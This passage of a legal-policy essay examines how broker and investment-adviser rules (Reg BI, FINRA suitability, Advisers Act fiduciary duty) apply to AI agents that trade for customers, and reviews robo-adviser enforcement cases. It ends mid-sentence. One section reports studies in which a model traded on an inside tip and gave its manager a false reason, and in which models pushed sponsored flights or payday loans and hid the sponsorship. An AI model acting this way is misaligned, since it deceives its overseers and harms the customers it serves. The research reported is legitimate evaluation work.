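An executing agent might make a recommendation by doing nothing. Under Rule 2111, a broker's silence about a share is not a recommendation to hold it. But Reg BI covers implicit recommendations to hold when a broker has agreed to monitor the account, according to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary of the SEC's explanation of the rule. A standing instruction for a firm-run agent to watch a portfolio around the clock looks a lot like an agreement to monitor it. If a regulator accepted that, the firm would be accountable for an agent that checked a collapsing share every hour and kept it. The firm would argue that it had supplied a tool and the customer had set the schedule. No regulator seems to have ruled on the point.

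The timing of disclosure is also a problem. Robinhood warned testers that, when the agent trades unattended, they might not see information "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". Reg BI accepts disclosure made before the recommendation, so a broker can deal with much of its disclosure obligation in advance. Advance disclosure works for standard fees and known conflicts, but less well for a conflict that arises from one trade while the customer is asleep.

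### A customer-connected agent

When a customer links Claude or ChatGPT to a brokerage account, the broker receives orders it did not recommend. Reg BI applies only to brokers, dealers and the people who work for them, so it doesn't cover an AI company that is none of these, however specific its model's advice.

Robinhood (2026) acknowledged in its launch disclosures that agentic trading differs from "traditional self-directed investing", though it still classes the accounts as self-directed. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC whether using a third-party agent reduces the broker's duties. Under Reg BI's current wording, it probably doesn't change them, because the duties apply when the broker recommends a trade, even if an outside agent places the order, and don't apply when the broker recommends nothing.

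A broker may have no duty under Reg BI to step in even if it suspects that a connected agent is making foolish trades in a retired customer's account. Other rules, including those on firm supervision, may require the broker to act.

### Rankings, promotions and ready-made prompts

Brokers also encourage customers to use agents, and that encouragement can become a recommendation. Robinhood advertises ready-made in-app agents that scan the market, review a portfolio, build watchlists and trade. Robinhood says the share symbols in its pictures are not recommendations. FINRA's FAQ partly supports this position, because marketing material by itself ordinarily isn't a recommendation. An AI agent is also not a security, so praising one is not automatically advice about shares.

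However, both rules cover investment strategies, and Reg BI expressly covers recommendations about accounts. The SEC was thinking mainly of choices such as whether to open a brokerage or an advisory account, or whether to move a pension. But a message urging a particular customer to move savings into an agentic account could also count as a recommendation under this wording, whereas a billboard for the same product would not.

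An alphabetical list of compatible models is not a recommendation, but a ranking could be. If a broker ranked agents by last month's returns and labelled the first one its "top pick", whether that was a recommendation under Reg BI would depend on what the agent did. An agent that always day-trades small technology companies is close to being a strategy, and FINRA treats advice to take up day trading as a recommendation. A general model such as GPT-6 Sol has no fixed strategy to recommend. Customers might still put money into it because of the ranking, which is a reason for regulators to look at rankings even where Reg BI doesn't apply.

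A broker is most likely to make an accidental recommendation through the prompts it offers customers. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes sample prompts for building portfolios, automating strategies and rebalancing. "Build me a portfolio" suggests no particular investment when every customer sees it. A ready-made prompt to buy shares after each 2% fall describes a strategy, which may be an illustration or a suggestion depending on how the broker presents it. If a button appears because one customer has 60% of an account in a single chip maker, and tapping it sells the excess, it is very hard to describe the button as anything other than a recommendation.

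In a 2001 notice that the FAQ cites, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, said that a tool that suggests a mix of general asset classes does not by itself trigger the suitability rule. The more the tool narrows a class, for instance by listing companies within it, the more likely its output is to be a recommendation. The same approach works for prompts. A broker's messages can also add up, so an alert about falling prices, a ranking of agents and a pre-filled prompt could together be a recommendation even if none of them would be one alone.

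### What the agent has to know about the customer

A broker cannot judge whether an investment fits without knowing the customer. Under Reg BI, the customer's investment profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs, risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. Liquidity needs are how quickly the customer may have to turn investments into cash without a large loss. Risk tolerance covers both willingness to lose money and the ability to bear the loss.

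An agent could be quite good at gathering this information. People often explain more in conversation than on a form, and an agent can ask a follow-up question when a customer wants both complete safety and to double their money quickly. FINRA expects a firm to resolve such conflicts. Asking the customer is ordinarily enough, and the firm can usually rely on the answers. It may not be able to rely on them if its questions were confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or other warning signs suggest the information is wrong. An agent would have to notice confusion in typed messages, without the cues a human broker might hear in a customer's voice.

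Brokerage data alone would leave most of the customer's profile blank. Robinhood's testing agreement lists the data it sends to the model's supplier, including account types, buying power, holdings, purchase costs, past orders and watchlists. It does not list age, income, goals or time horizon. The agent might learn these details if the customer mentioned them, because it keeps a memory drawn from the customer's account and past conversations. Testers could ask to see and correct that memory. A generic prompt won't elicit the missing details, and Debevoise warns that a broker relying on the output of such a prompt, without further checks, would probably violate Reg BI.

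Language models also tend to fill gaps in customer information with plausible guesses. FINRA does not let a broker make assumptions about information a customer declines to provide. A customer who has bought options three times may look experienced and tolerant of risk when they were copying a friend. A customer who writes "I don't mind big swings" has shown that they are willing to take risk, but not that they have enough savings to withstand the losses.

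FINRA allows one customer to have different profiles for different accounts, but a firm cannot use details from one account to justify a recommendation in another. Someone might keep $1,700 in an agentic account for speculation and the rest of their savings in a conservative account. An agent that reads both accounts and has a single memory could easily apply the speculative profile to the conservative account.

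The rule about "anything else the customer discloses" may be the most demanding part for chatbots. A customer asking about a share might mention that their employer is about to close. A human broker who ignored this on the telephone could later deny having heard it, but if a firm logs its agent's conversations, a regulator can see both what the customer disclosed and what the agent bought next.

Profiles also go out of date. SEC record-keeping rules require brokers to send customers their account details for checking within 30 days of opening an account and at least every 36 months after that. This applies only to accounts for which the broker has had to judge suitability, so a purely self-directed account is exempt. An agent that trades daily could make decisions on about 750 trading days before anyone had to confirm the profile. Each recommendation is judged as of the time the broker makes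 it, so a firm could not defend a bad one simply by showing that the next check was not due yet. An agent's memory doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent may keep investing for a house deposit long after the customer has bought the house.

### Excessive trading when trades are nearly free

Regulators use two main ratios to spot excessive trading. Turnover is a year's purchases divided by the average equity in the account. The cost-to-equity ratio is a year's trading costs divided by the same average equity, which is the return the account must earn to break even.

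An agent managing an account with average equity of $20,000 might buy $4,000 of shares on each of 250 trading days, selling about as much to fund the purchases. It would buy $1 million of shares a year, giving the account a turnover of 50. If buying and later selling costs 0.10% of each purchase, mainly because of the gap between buying and selling prices, the yearly cost would be $1,000 and the cost-to-equity ratio 5%.

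The customary signs of excessive trading are a turnover above 6 or a cost ratio above 20%. The agent's turnover is above 48, but its cost ratio is only about 5%. FINRA's FAQ describes cost ratios above 12% as very strong evidence of excessive trading and cites some stricter decisions, including one that found 8.7% excessive, but the agent's ratio is below these figures too.

The two ratios give different results because trades used to cost more. The cost ratio equals turnover multiplied by the cost per dollar of purchases. A turnover of 6 produces a 20% cost ratio only if each purchase costs about 3.3%, which is plausible for an old-fashioned broker on commission. At 0.10%, turnover would have to reach 200 to produce the same ratio, so the agent would have to buy $16,000 of shares every trading day in a $20,000 account. Even a flat commission of $10 on each purchase and each sale, roughly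 what several large online brokers charged in the mid-2010s, would have cost the example account $5,000 a year, or 25% of its value.

The cost test can still flag an agent that trades often enough. Robinhood's testers could set automations to run as often as every minute. An agent that bought $100 of shares every minute of a normal 390-minute trading day would have a turnover of nearly 490 and a cost ratio of almost 49%.

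Commission-free trading also weakens the usual explanation for excessive trading by brokers, which is that they recommend trades to collect commissions. Robinhood instead receives payments from trading firms, and these typically reflect how much the firms expect to earn from its customers' orders, according to The Information. Agents that react quickly to news could be harder for the firms to profit from and bring Robinhood less per order, while agents with predictable strategies could bring it more. The broker still has some reason to want more trading, but the payment is small and the customer never sees it as a charge.

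Trading with a low cost ratio can still harm the customer. Losing 5% a year would consume most of what investors usually hope to earn from shares, and an index fund can cost less than 0.10%. The ratio also leaves out tax. Finder notes that Robinhood's agentic account cannot be a retirement account, so any overall profit would be taxable. The example agent holds shares for about five trading days on average, so the higher American rates for short-term gains would apply.

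Reg BI gives regulators room to act on this. Its text sets no numerical limit and does not require proof that the broker controlled the account, a condition that FINRA's older guidance still describes. It requires that a series of recommended trades not be excessive in light of the customer's profile. A turnover of 50 would be hard to defend for someone saving for retirement, even at a cost of 5%, but easier to defend for someone who had asked to day-trade with money they could afford to lose. Courts have presumed that trading is excessive when turnover exceeds 6, but they developed that presumption in cases about brokers on commission, and a commission-free firm would contest it.

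All of this applies only if the broker recommended the trades. A firm whose own agent chose the shares in the example could face a claim of excessive trading. If the customer had instead connected ChatGPT and it had placed the same orders, the quantitative test would not apply.

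## Fiduciary duty when software exercises discretion

A customer who lets an agent trade without approval for each order gives up what the rules call discretion over the account. Accepting discretion can change a broker's legal status. In 2019 the SEC took the view that unlimited discretion over a customer's account goes beyond the incidental advice the Advisers Act lets brokers give. To stay within that limit, a broker whose own agent picks shares around the clock would have to argue that the customer still holds the discretion because they wrote the instruction.

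A firm that loses this argument is an investment adviser and owes the client a fiduciary duty. It must serve the client with care and loyalty, and it may not put its own interest ahead of the client's. Unlike Reg BI, the duty covers the whole relationship, including months when the agent does nothing.

### The duty under section 206

The courts derived advisers' fiduciary duty from Section 206 of the Advisers Act, which forbids advisers to defraud their clients but doesn't mention fiduciaries. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm had been buying shares for itself shortly before recommending them to clients as long-term investments, then selling its own at a profit once the price rose. The Court held that the SEC could get an injunction forcing the firm to disclose this, because the practice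 "operates as a fraud or deceit" on clients. The SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to hurt anyone or that any client had lost money.

The fullest official account of the duty is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which also covers robo-advisers. It divides the duty into care and loyalty. Care has three main parts:

- **Advice in the client's best interest.** The adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and must reasonably believe that its advice serves them.
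- **Best execution.** An adviser that chooses the broker must seek the most favourable total cost or proceeds for the client's trades.
- **Monitoring.** The adviser must provide advice and monitoring over the course of the relationship, to the extent that the two sides have agreed.

The duty of loyalty requires an adviser to eliminate each conflict of interest, or to disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. It covers any conflict that might tilt the advice "consciously or unconsciously", a phrase the SEC took from *Capital Gains*. This wording suits software because it does not require proof of intent. Courts have held that negligence is enough to breach one part of section 206, so a firm could be liable for failing to notice that its agent favoured the firm's own products.

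The client cannot waive the duty. The SEC gives three examples of contract terms that conflict with the Act: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. It also sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser could properly ask a retail client to sign away liability that the law doesn't let the client waive. If Robinhood's in-app agent made the company an adviser, the statement in capitals that the agent is not an adviser would be no defence.

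An adviser and client can still agree on the scope of the service. A firm could run an agent that manages $1,700 in technology shares and ignores the rest of the client's finances, provided the client understood and accepted that limit. The SEC borrows this reasoning from agency law, the rules on people who act for others. Someone who consents to a specific kind of transaction can weigh its risks. Consent to "whatever the agent decides" looks much more like a general release, which people sign without being able to foresee how the other side will use it.

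### Who judges whether a trade serves the client

The duty of care requires the adviser itself to hold the reasonable belief. At a traditional firm, a portfolio manager holds it. At a robo-adviser with fixed rules, staff can form it in advance by examining a small set of portfolios and the rules that match them to customers' answers. But when an agent buys a share minutes after finding a news story, the firm's staff may not have any belief about that share.

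A firm can have the model explain in writing why a trade suits the client, and keep the explanation on file. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the same model that chose the trade and may not describe what led to it. Debevoise's lawyers warn that an adviser who blindly follows an AI's suggestions risks breaching the duty of care, and they recommend that a qualified professional evaluate each suggestion first. They concede that people will struggle to do this quickly enough when a trade loses value by the minute. Human review of every order would also remove most of the reason for having an agent, and a reviewer who approved hundreds a day would soon do so out of habit.

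A more workable approach is for the firm to form its belief about a range of trades. It could restrict the agent to certain securities, cap the size of each holding, require a minimum in cash and set these limits separately for each client. It would then test how the agent chose within them. The firm would believe that any permitted trade was tolerable for this client and that the agent chose among them competently. This is weaker than a belief about each trade, though it resembles the belief a firm holds when it gives a junior manager a mandate. The SEC does not appear to have said whether this weaker belief is enough when an agent picks its own shares.

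Testing an AI agent cannot make up for missing information about the client. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*. If two clients look identical in the data an agent receives but need different portfolios, no method of choosing from that data can guarantee the best portfolio for both, however capable the agent is. In a simulation with invented clients and real exchange rates and bond yields, the agent's instructions left out money that clients would soon owe. The agent followed those instructions and twice left a client short of cash. A firm that checked only whether the agent had followed its instructions would have missed the problem.

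Best execution matters more as an agent trades more. The example account in the section on suitability held $20,000 and bought $1 million of shares a year. If a broker's prices were 0.02% worse on each purchase, the client would lose $200 a year, or 1% of the account. An investor who bought $20,000 of shares once and held them would lose $4. An adviser whose agent can trade only through the firm's own brokerage has already chosen the broker, so the firm must compare that broker's results with what others could get. If trading firms also pay the brokerage for sending them orders, the choice raises a conflict of interest.

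A firm whose software monitors accounts constantly probably has to do more to meet its fiduciary duty, although the standard is the same for every firm. The SEC ties an adviser's obligations to the functions it has agreed to perform. A firm that agreed to quarterly reviews does not breach its duty just because a share collapsed between them, but one that advertised hourly checks by an agent with authority to sell could not defend itself by pointing to a quarterly schedule.

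Monitoring also affects what the firm knows. The SEC says that learning of a client's retirement or divorce could oblige an adviser to ask again about the client's circumstances. An agent might learn of such an event from a chat message the same day, while a human adviser might not hear of it until an annual meeting. This does not create a duty to trade more. A sensible firm would define the service as regular checks against the client's goals, because an agent that reacted to every fall in price could do more harm than one that checked quarterly.

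### Conflicts inside a model

The easiest conflict to disclose is one in the list of products an agent chooses from. If the list is made up of funds that the firm's sister company manages, the firm knows this and can tell clients. In the Schwab case, the conflict was in the portfolio design itself, because the robo-adviser portfolios held cash that earned the company money.

A conflict of interest is harder to disclose when it lies in the reward function, the score that training teaches a model to increase. If a firm scored its agent on revenue, the conflict would be obvious, but its effect would be spread across everything the agent did rather than tied to a particular product. Other conflicts are less obvious. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that AI developers can have a conflict of loyalty when engagement, retention or satisfaction metrics shape how they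 train their assistants. A trading agent trained partly on whether customers came back might learn to trade often, because frequent trading is more entertaining than holding an index fund.

A line in the terms about possible bias would not cure this. Under the 2019 interpretation, an adviser can't say that it "may" have a conflict when it does have one, and the disclosure has to be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Few retail clients could make that decision from a description of a reward function. An adviser that cannot explain a conflict well enough to get informed consent must eliminate the conflict or reduce it until informed consent is possible. That is hard for a firm that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic and doesn't know in detail what the supplier rewarded in training.

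A bias that comes from training data may not be a conflict of interest. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models favour well-known brands when they recommend products. A lesser-known brand could overcome this in head-to-head comparisons by adding authoritative claims, such as invented clinical evidence, which had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 rating points. When every brand did this, the models went back to recommending the well-known one. An investing agent might similarly favour well-known companies, or those with the most confident press releases. An adviser with no stake in those companies has no conflict to disclose, but its agent is performing badly, which is a problem under the duty of care. If the firm sells the fund that the model favours, and keeps the model for that reason, the bias is also a conflict.

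The model's supplier may have its own interests. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment in which coding agents could choose which company's AI tools to build into a program. Claude chose tools from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's nearly every time. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. The agents may have been more familiar with their makers' tools, and the experiment did not involve choosing shares. But it does show that a model can favor its supplier's products even when the firm renting it never asked for that.

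Firms could test for such preferences by giving the agent the same choice many times with the product names swapped, then tell clients how often the name alone changed the result. "Our agent picked our own fund in 40% of tests, and in 25% when we hid the name" would mean more to most people than an account of the training data. Clients may also be entitled to know how well the software performs. Debevoise points to the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital, which did not disclose that an algorithm was managing a significant part of clients' assets and doing worse than the firm's human traders. BlueCrest's general references to "quantitative strategies" were not adequate disclosure.

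### Tests of whether models put the customer first

An early test of a trading agent concerned lawbreaking rather than disloyalty to a client. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, manage a simulated portfolio and gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason.

More recent experiments measure loyalty directly, mostly outside finance. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the assistant to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored flight and an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors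 at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An adviser may consider a client's wealth when judging how much risk to suggest, but owes rich and poor clients the same loyalty.

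In a further experiment the researchers varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted this equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c − s) / w + γ × r × s

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The coefficient β measures the weight the model gives to the extra cost to the customer, γ the weight it gives to the company's commission, and α its preference for the sponsor before either is considered. For a loyal adviser, γ would be zero and α very low. Most models moderately to strongly favoured the sponsor. They responded fairly reliably to the cost to the customer, and less consistently to the size of the commission. The models therefore seem to have recommended sponsored flights mostly because they were sponsored, rather than to earn a higher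 commission. The researchers caution that models which nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to react to a higher commission.

The models also often failed to disclose sponsorship. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor, and most models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that recommended the expensive flight least often, failed to mention it 98% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or journey times. A firm with a duty to disclose conflicts should therefore put the disclosure in a fixed part of its app rather than rely on the model to mention it.

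In the most worrying test, which was also the closest to personal finance, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The company had instructed the models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans in at most 1% of trials, while each of the other nine models tested did so in at least 60%.

The assistants did roughly what the company asked, but if the company is a fiduciary, it is in breach because it wrote the instruction. The experiments also show that most models would not protect a client from a firm's bad instructions. Even when Wu and colleagues told the models to act only for the customer, many still recommended the sponsor, though less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under nearly every version of the instructions, including some that told them to consider only the customer.

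Customers can defend themselves quite easily if they know how. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, to the customer's message removed the preference for the sponsor in all of them. The paper identifies harmful sponsored products as the exception that matters for policy. But a client who has given an agent discretion is not there to ask for a table before each trade, and the duty of loyalty exists so that clients need not watch for this kind of preference.

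These results apply only partly to trading agents. Funds are harder to compare than two flights that differ mainly in price, the researchers created the conflict through prompts rather than training, and Robinhood's agents run on newer models. The evidence from finance is consistent with these results but more limited. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on a range of financial tasks, and all fell short on fiduciary alignment and disclosure, including models that did well on safety. WealthSchema's FiduciaryBench, from September 2026, covers American rules more directly, with tasks on professional conduct and financial planning linked to source documents.

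### The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive analytics

The SEC once proposed to deal with conflicts in software by restricting them directly. In July 2023 it published a draft rule for brokers and advisers on what it called predictive data analytics. The draft covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment behaviour or outcomes, whenever a firm used it in dealing with investors. A firm would have had to work through several steps:

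1. Identify each such use and test whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account.
2. Decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of investors'.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep written policies and records of the whole process.

Under the existing duty, an adviser can often keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict and the client consents. The proposal's third step, its main change for advisers, would have removed that option where the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the client's. For brokers, the proposal would have applied even without a recommendation. It would have covered an app's notifications, its design features and any discretion the firm exercised over an account, so a broker could not have avoided the rule by saying that its in-app agent recommended nothing. It probably would not have covered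 an agent that a customer connected from outside, since the broker would not have been the one using it.

Brokers, advisers and the SEC's two Republican commissioners objected strongly. The definition was so wide that it could have covered a spreadsheet. Critics also argued that existing duties already covered conflicts, that disclosure and consent had served investors well, and that the cost of testing would lead firms to drop useful tools. A firm may also be unable to prove that a large model with billions of parameters gives no weight to the firm's interests.

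The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. It would have to draft a new proposal to return to the subject, as the House Democrats urged in their June 2026 letter.

The objection to the definition was a good one, but a narrower rule could meet it. The SEC could limit the rule to systems that choose and place trades without approval, which would exclude spreadsheets and cover the cases in which clients are least able to protect themselves. The problem of proof is harder to solve. The SEC could require evidence from tests, such as the name-swapping experiment, instead of proof that no conflict remained. That would be imperfect, but advisers are already expected to know about their conflicts under the present duty, and they can't do that for an agent without testing it.

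### Whether an agent can be a fiduciary

In law, the firm is the fiduciary and the AI agent is its tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, because a legal agent has to be a person. Treating the AI agent as the fiduciary would also be impractical, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so a client who sued it would recover nothing.

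Kurz and colleagues reach a similar position through economics. They describe wealth management with AI as two nested delegations, from client to manager and from manager to AI. In the standard theory, a principal controls an agent through pay because the agent has interests of its own. The researchers model the AI as having no such interests, so pay has no effect and the manager instead controls it by specifying its objective, the choices open to it and the information it may rely on. Because the manager owes loyalty to the client and writes the AI's objective, the manager remains responsible for a bad objective even if the AI carries it out perfectly.

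They propose that the manager write the conflict down. After ruling out anything that breaks the law or the client's mandate, the AI would maximise

λ × (value to the client) + (1 − λ) × (value to the manager)

with a minimum for each side, and the client and a reviewer would be able to see the weight λ. In the simulation, the software chose a more expensive service than the best one for the client in six of eight cases. This cost the clients between €1,178 and €2,264 and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381.

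A high λ, the weight on the client's value, can be misleading if the client's and manager's gains are counted in different units. If λ is 0.95 but the specification counts the client's value in units of €100,000 and the manager's in units of €1,000, one euro for the manager adds as much to the total as about €5.30 for the client. The paper warns about this and proposes that reviewers check what each decision cost the client in euros. It is written for Switzerland, Germany and Austria. In the United States, an adviser would have to eliminate or disclose any weight on its own revenue as a conflict of interest, and it still could not put its own interest first. Writing the weight down would at least help the SEC find it. A client who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether the software favored the client or the manager.

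Other writers want the agent itself to meet a fiduciary standard. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) imagines a person who tells an AI to maximise the chance of a comfortable retirement and gets a result that technically fits the request but isn't what they wanted. The paper argues that adding "serve as a fiduciary to me" would draw on everything the model has learned about what fiduciaries must not do, which is far more than anyone could list as rules. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* also supports a fiduciary standard for AI agents. It argues that if makers object that they don't understand their agents well enough to guarantee loyalty, and this is true, it is a reason not to deploy them. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* presents a report by Sally Hubbard that proposes a softer alternative, in which either agents must work for their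 users or users must understand when an agent is working for a company.

These proposals are compatible with the law as long as "the agent must be loyal" describes how the software must behave and the firm is liable when it doesn't. They would be harmful if a firm could use its agent's fiduciary status as a substitute for its own. Instructing a model to be a fiduciary is easy and may help, but given how GPT-5.1 responded to instructions to favour the customer, a firm would need to test the result before relying on it.

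When a customer connects an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription to a brokerage account, there may be no adviser to owe the fiduciary duty. Lange would place it on the AI developer. He argues that a fiduciary relationship can arise from the facts when one side undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. A developer does this by designing an assistant to seem attentive and to encourage users to share personal information. A general assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal details, would qualify. The developer would then owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour, whatever its terms of service said. Where two companies share control of a system, as Robinhood and its model suppliers do, they would share the duties.

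Lange makes an ethical argument that draws on legal doctrine, and he acknowledges that a related proposal, to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data, has met sustained criticism. Under the Advisers Act, by contrast, a customer's reliance on a chatbot does not put its maker in the business of advising on securities. A state court could find a fiduciary relationship under common law, or Congress could create one. Until then, a customer who connects their own agent has less protection than a robo-adviser's client, even though the robo-adviser uses much simpler software.

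## Regulators' guidance and enforcement on robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are the closest precedent for AI agents that trade. They exercise discretion over ordinary customers' money, often without the customer dealing with a human adviser, and the SEC has spent about ten years working out how the Advisers Act applies to them. No order against a firm over an AI agent's trades seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the robo-adviser cases are the best evidence of what the SEC would punish.

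### The 2017 guidance

In February 2017, the staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management issued guidance for robo-advisers. The full text is in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The staff assumed that robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as any other adviser, and focused on three areas where software makes that duty harder to meet.

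A robo-adviser's client may never speak to a person, and may have only written disclosures to rely on. SEC staff suggested telling clients that an algorithm manages the account, what it assumes and when people might override it. The adviser should also tell them about behaviour they might not welcome, such as rebalancing without regard to market conditions. If another company built the algorithm, the adviser should explain any resulting conflict of interest. The staff's example was a developer that gives the adviser a discount while the algorithm directs clients into products that pay the developer a fee.

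Some robo-advisers built portfolios from questionnaires that asked for little more than a client's age, income and goals, and some gave clients no way to explain their answers. The staff asked firms to consider whether their questions were clear and collected enough information, and whether the software could flag contradictory answers.

The compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, requires every registered adviser to adopt written policies to prevent violations of the Advisers Act and to review those policies each year. SEC staff thought a robo-adviser's policies might cover testing the code before and after launch, overseeing outside developers, and telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

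A firm that rents its model will find the suggestion about code changes hard to follow, because it may not know what an update changed. The guidance is also weakly worded, and much of it lists things that firms "may wish to consider".

### What examiners found in 2021

The SEC's examiners then examined robo-advisers and published the results in November 2021. Nearly all the firms they examined received a deficiency letter, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). A deficiency letter is a private list of problems to fix, not a finding that the firm broke the law, and examiners often send them to traditional advisers too.

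Most firms had inadequate compliance programmes, and some had no policy for checking that their algorithms worked as intended. Many did not test whether the advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on questionnaires that collected only a few data points. More than half had contract terms limiting their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty. Nearly half of the firms that had registered with the SEC under an exemption for internet advisers did not qualify for it.

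Examiners also raised the problem that a firm managing thousands of accounts in much the same way can legally resemble a mutual fund, which would have to register as an investment company. A firm can avoid this under Rule 3a-4 if it treats clients as individuals. It must let them impose reasonable restrictions, contact them quarterly about changes in their circumstances, and give them access to staff who know about their account. Some robo-advisers didn't know the issue existed, and others claimed the rule's protection without meeting its conditions. An adviser that sold thousands of clients the same agent with the same instructions could also face this problem.

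The better firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly, usually with help from people outside the development team. Most firms restricted who could change the code and gave compliance staff advance notice of substantial changes. Firms with effective compliance programmes had no deficiencies in portfolio management, which suggests that the programmes helped, or at least that the same firms were careful in both areas.

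Dechert's lawyers complained that regulators treat the main strengths of automated advice, its scale and consistency, as a failure to treat clients individually. That complaint has some merit. They also objected that some of the examiners' expectations required compliance staff, portfolio managers and programmers to coordinate to a degree that was "not yet practicable". This objection is less persuasive, because a firm that can't check whether its software's advice suits its clients has little basis for believing that it does.

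### Promises the software did not keep

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018. The larger case was against Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion. Its software offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value so the client can deduct the loss from other gains or income. American tax law disallows the loss if the client buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days of the sale (a wash sale).

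From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale, but it had never programmed its software to do this. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found wash sales in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the tax-loss harvesting programme, though these made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. Wealthfront replied that the average client's harvesting yield had been 5.67% instead of 5.8%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (2018).

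Wealthfront's figure agrees with the SEC's, so the harm to most clients was probably slight. The SEC still found that Wealthfront had breached section 206(2), the antifraud provision for which negligence is enough, as well as the compliance rule and rules on advertising, client referrals, records and official filings. Among other things, Wealthfront had retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without saying who they were. It paid $250,000.

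Hedgeable, with about $81 million under management, got into trouble over a chart. It published a "Robo-Index" that compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors, and reported 4.2% a year for itself against -0.53% for them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) lists what was wrong with it:

- Hedgeable counted only 22 accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104. The clients who had stayed for a full calendar year were likely to be those who had done well.
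- It estimated the competitors' returns from portfolios it saw when signing up on their websites, and got some of the weights wrong.
- It presented two-year totals as annual returns. Its own annual figure should have been 2.07%.

Hedgeable's compliance chief had not realised that social media posts counted as marketing. The firm paid $80,000 for breaches of section 206(2) and the rules on advertising, compliance and records. The penalty was about 0.1% of the assets Hedgeable managed, while Wealthfront's was about 0.002% of the assets it managed.

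The SEC's April 2023 case against Betterment also concerned tax-loss harvesting. The SEC found that Betterment had failed to tell clients about a change in how often its software scanned their accounts and about a programming constraint that affected some of them. This time, it also found that two coding errors had stopped the software from harvesting some losses. Seward & Kissel (2023), a law firm, put the loss at about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, or roughly $160 per account. Betterment had also reserved the right to change its client agreements without notice and then made material changes without telling clients, which the SEC treated as a breach of fiduciary duty under section 206(2). Betterment paid a $9 million penalty.

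### Cash in a "free" portfolio

The largest robo-adviser case concerns Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which worked as Charles Schwab intended. Schwab launched the product in 2015 with no advisory fee, but required clients to keep part of their money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher rate than it paid them. The cash share ranged from 6% in the most aggressive portfolio to 29.4% in the most conservative, and averaged 12.5%.

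The SEC alleged that Schwab chose these cash amounts to earn its bank a minimum revenue and then built the portfolios around them, according to *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (Bergen, Bednar and Shamailova, 2022). Schwab had told clients that it set the amounts through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said in the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

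The cost to a client is easy to estimate:

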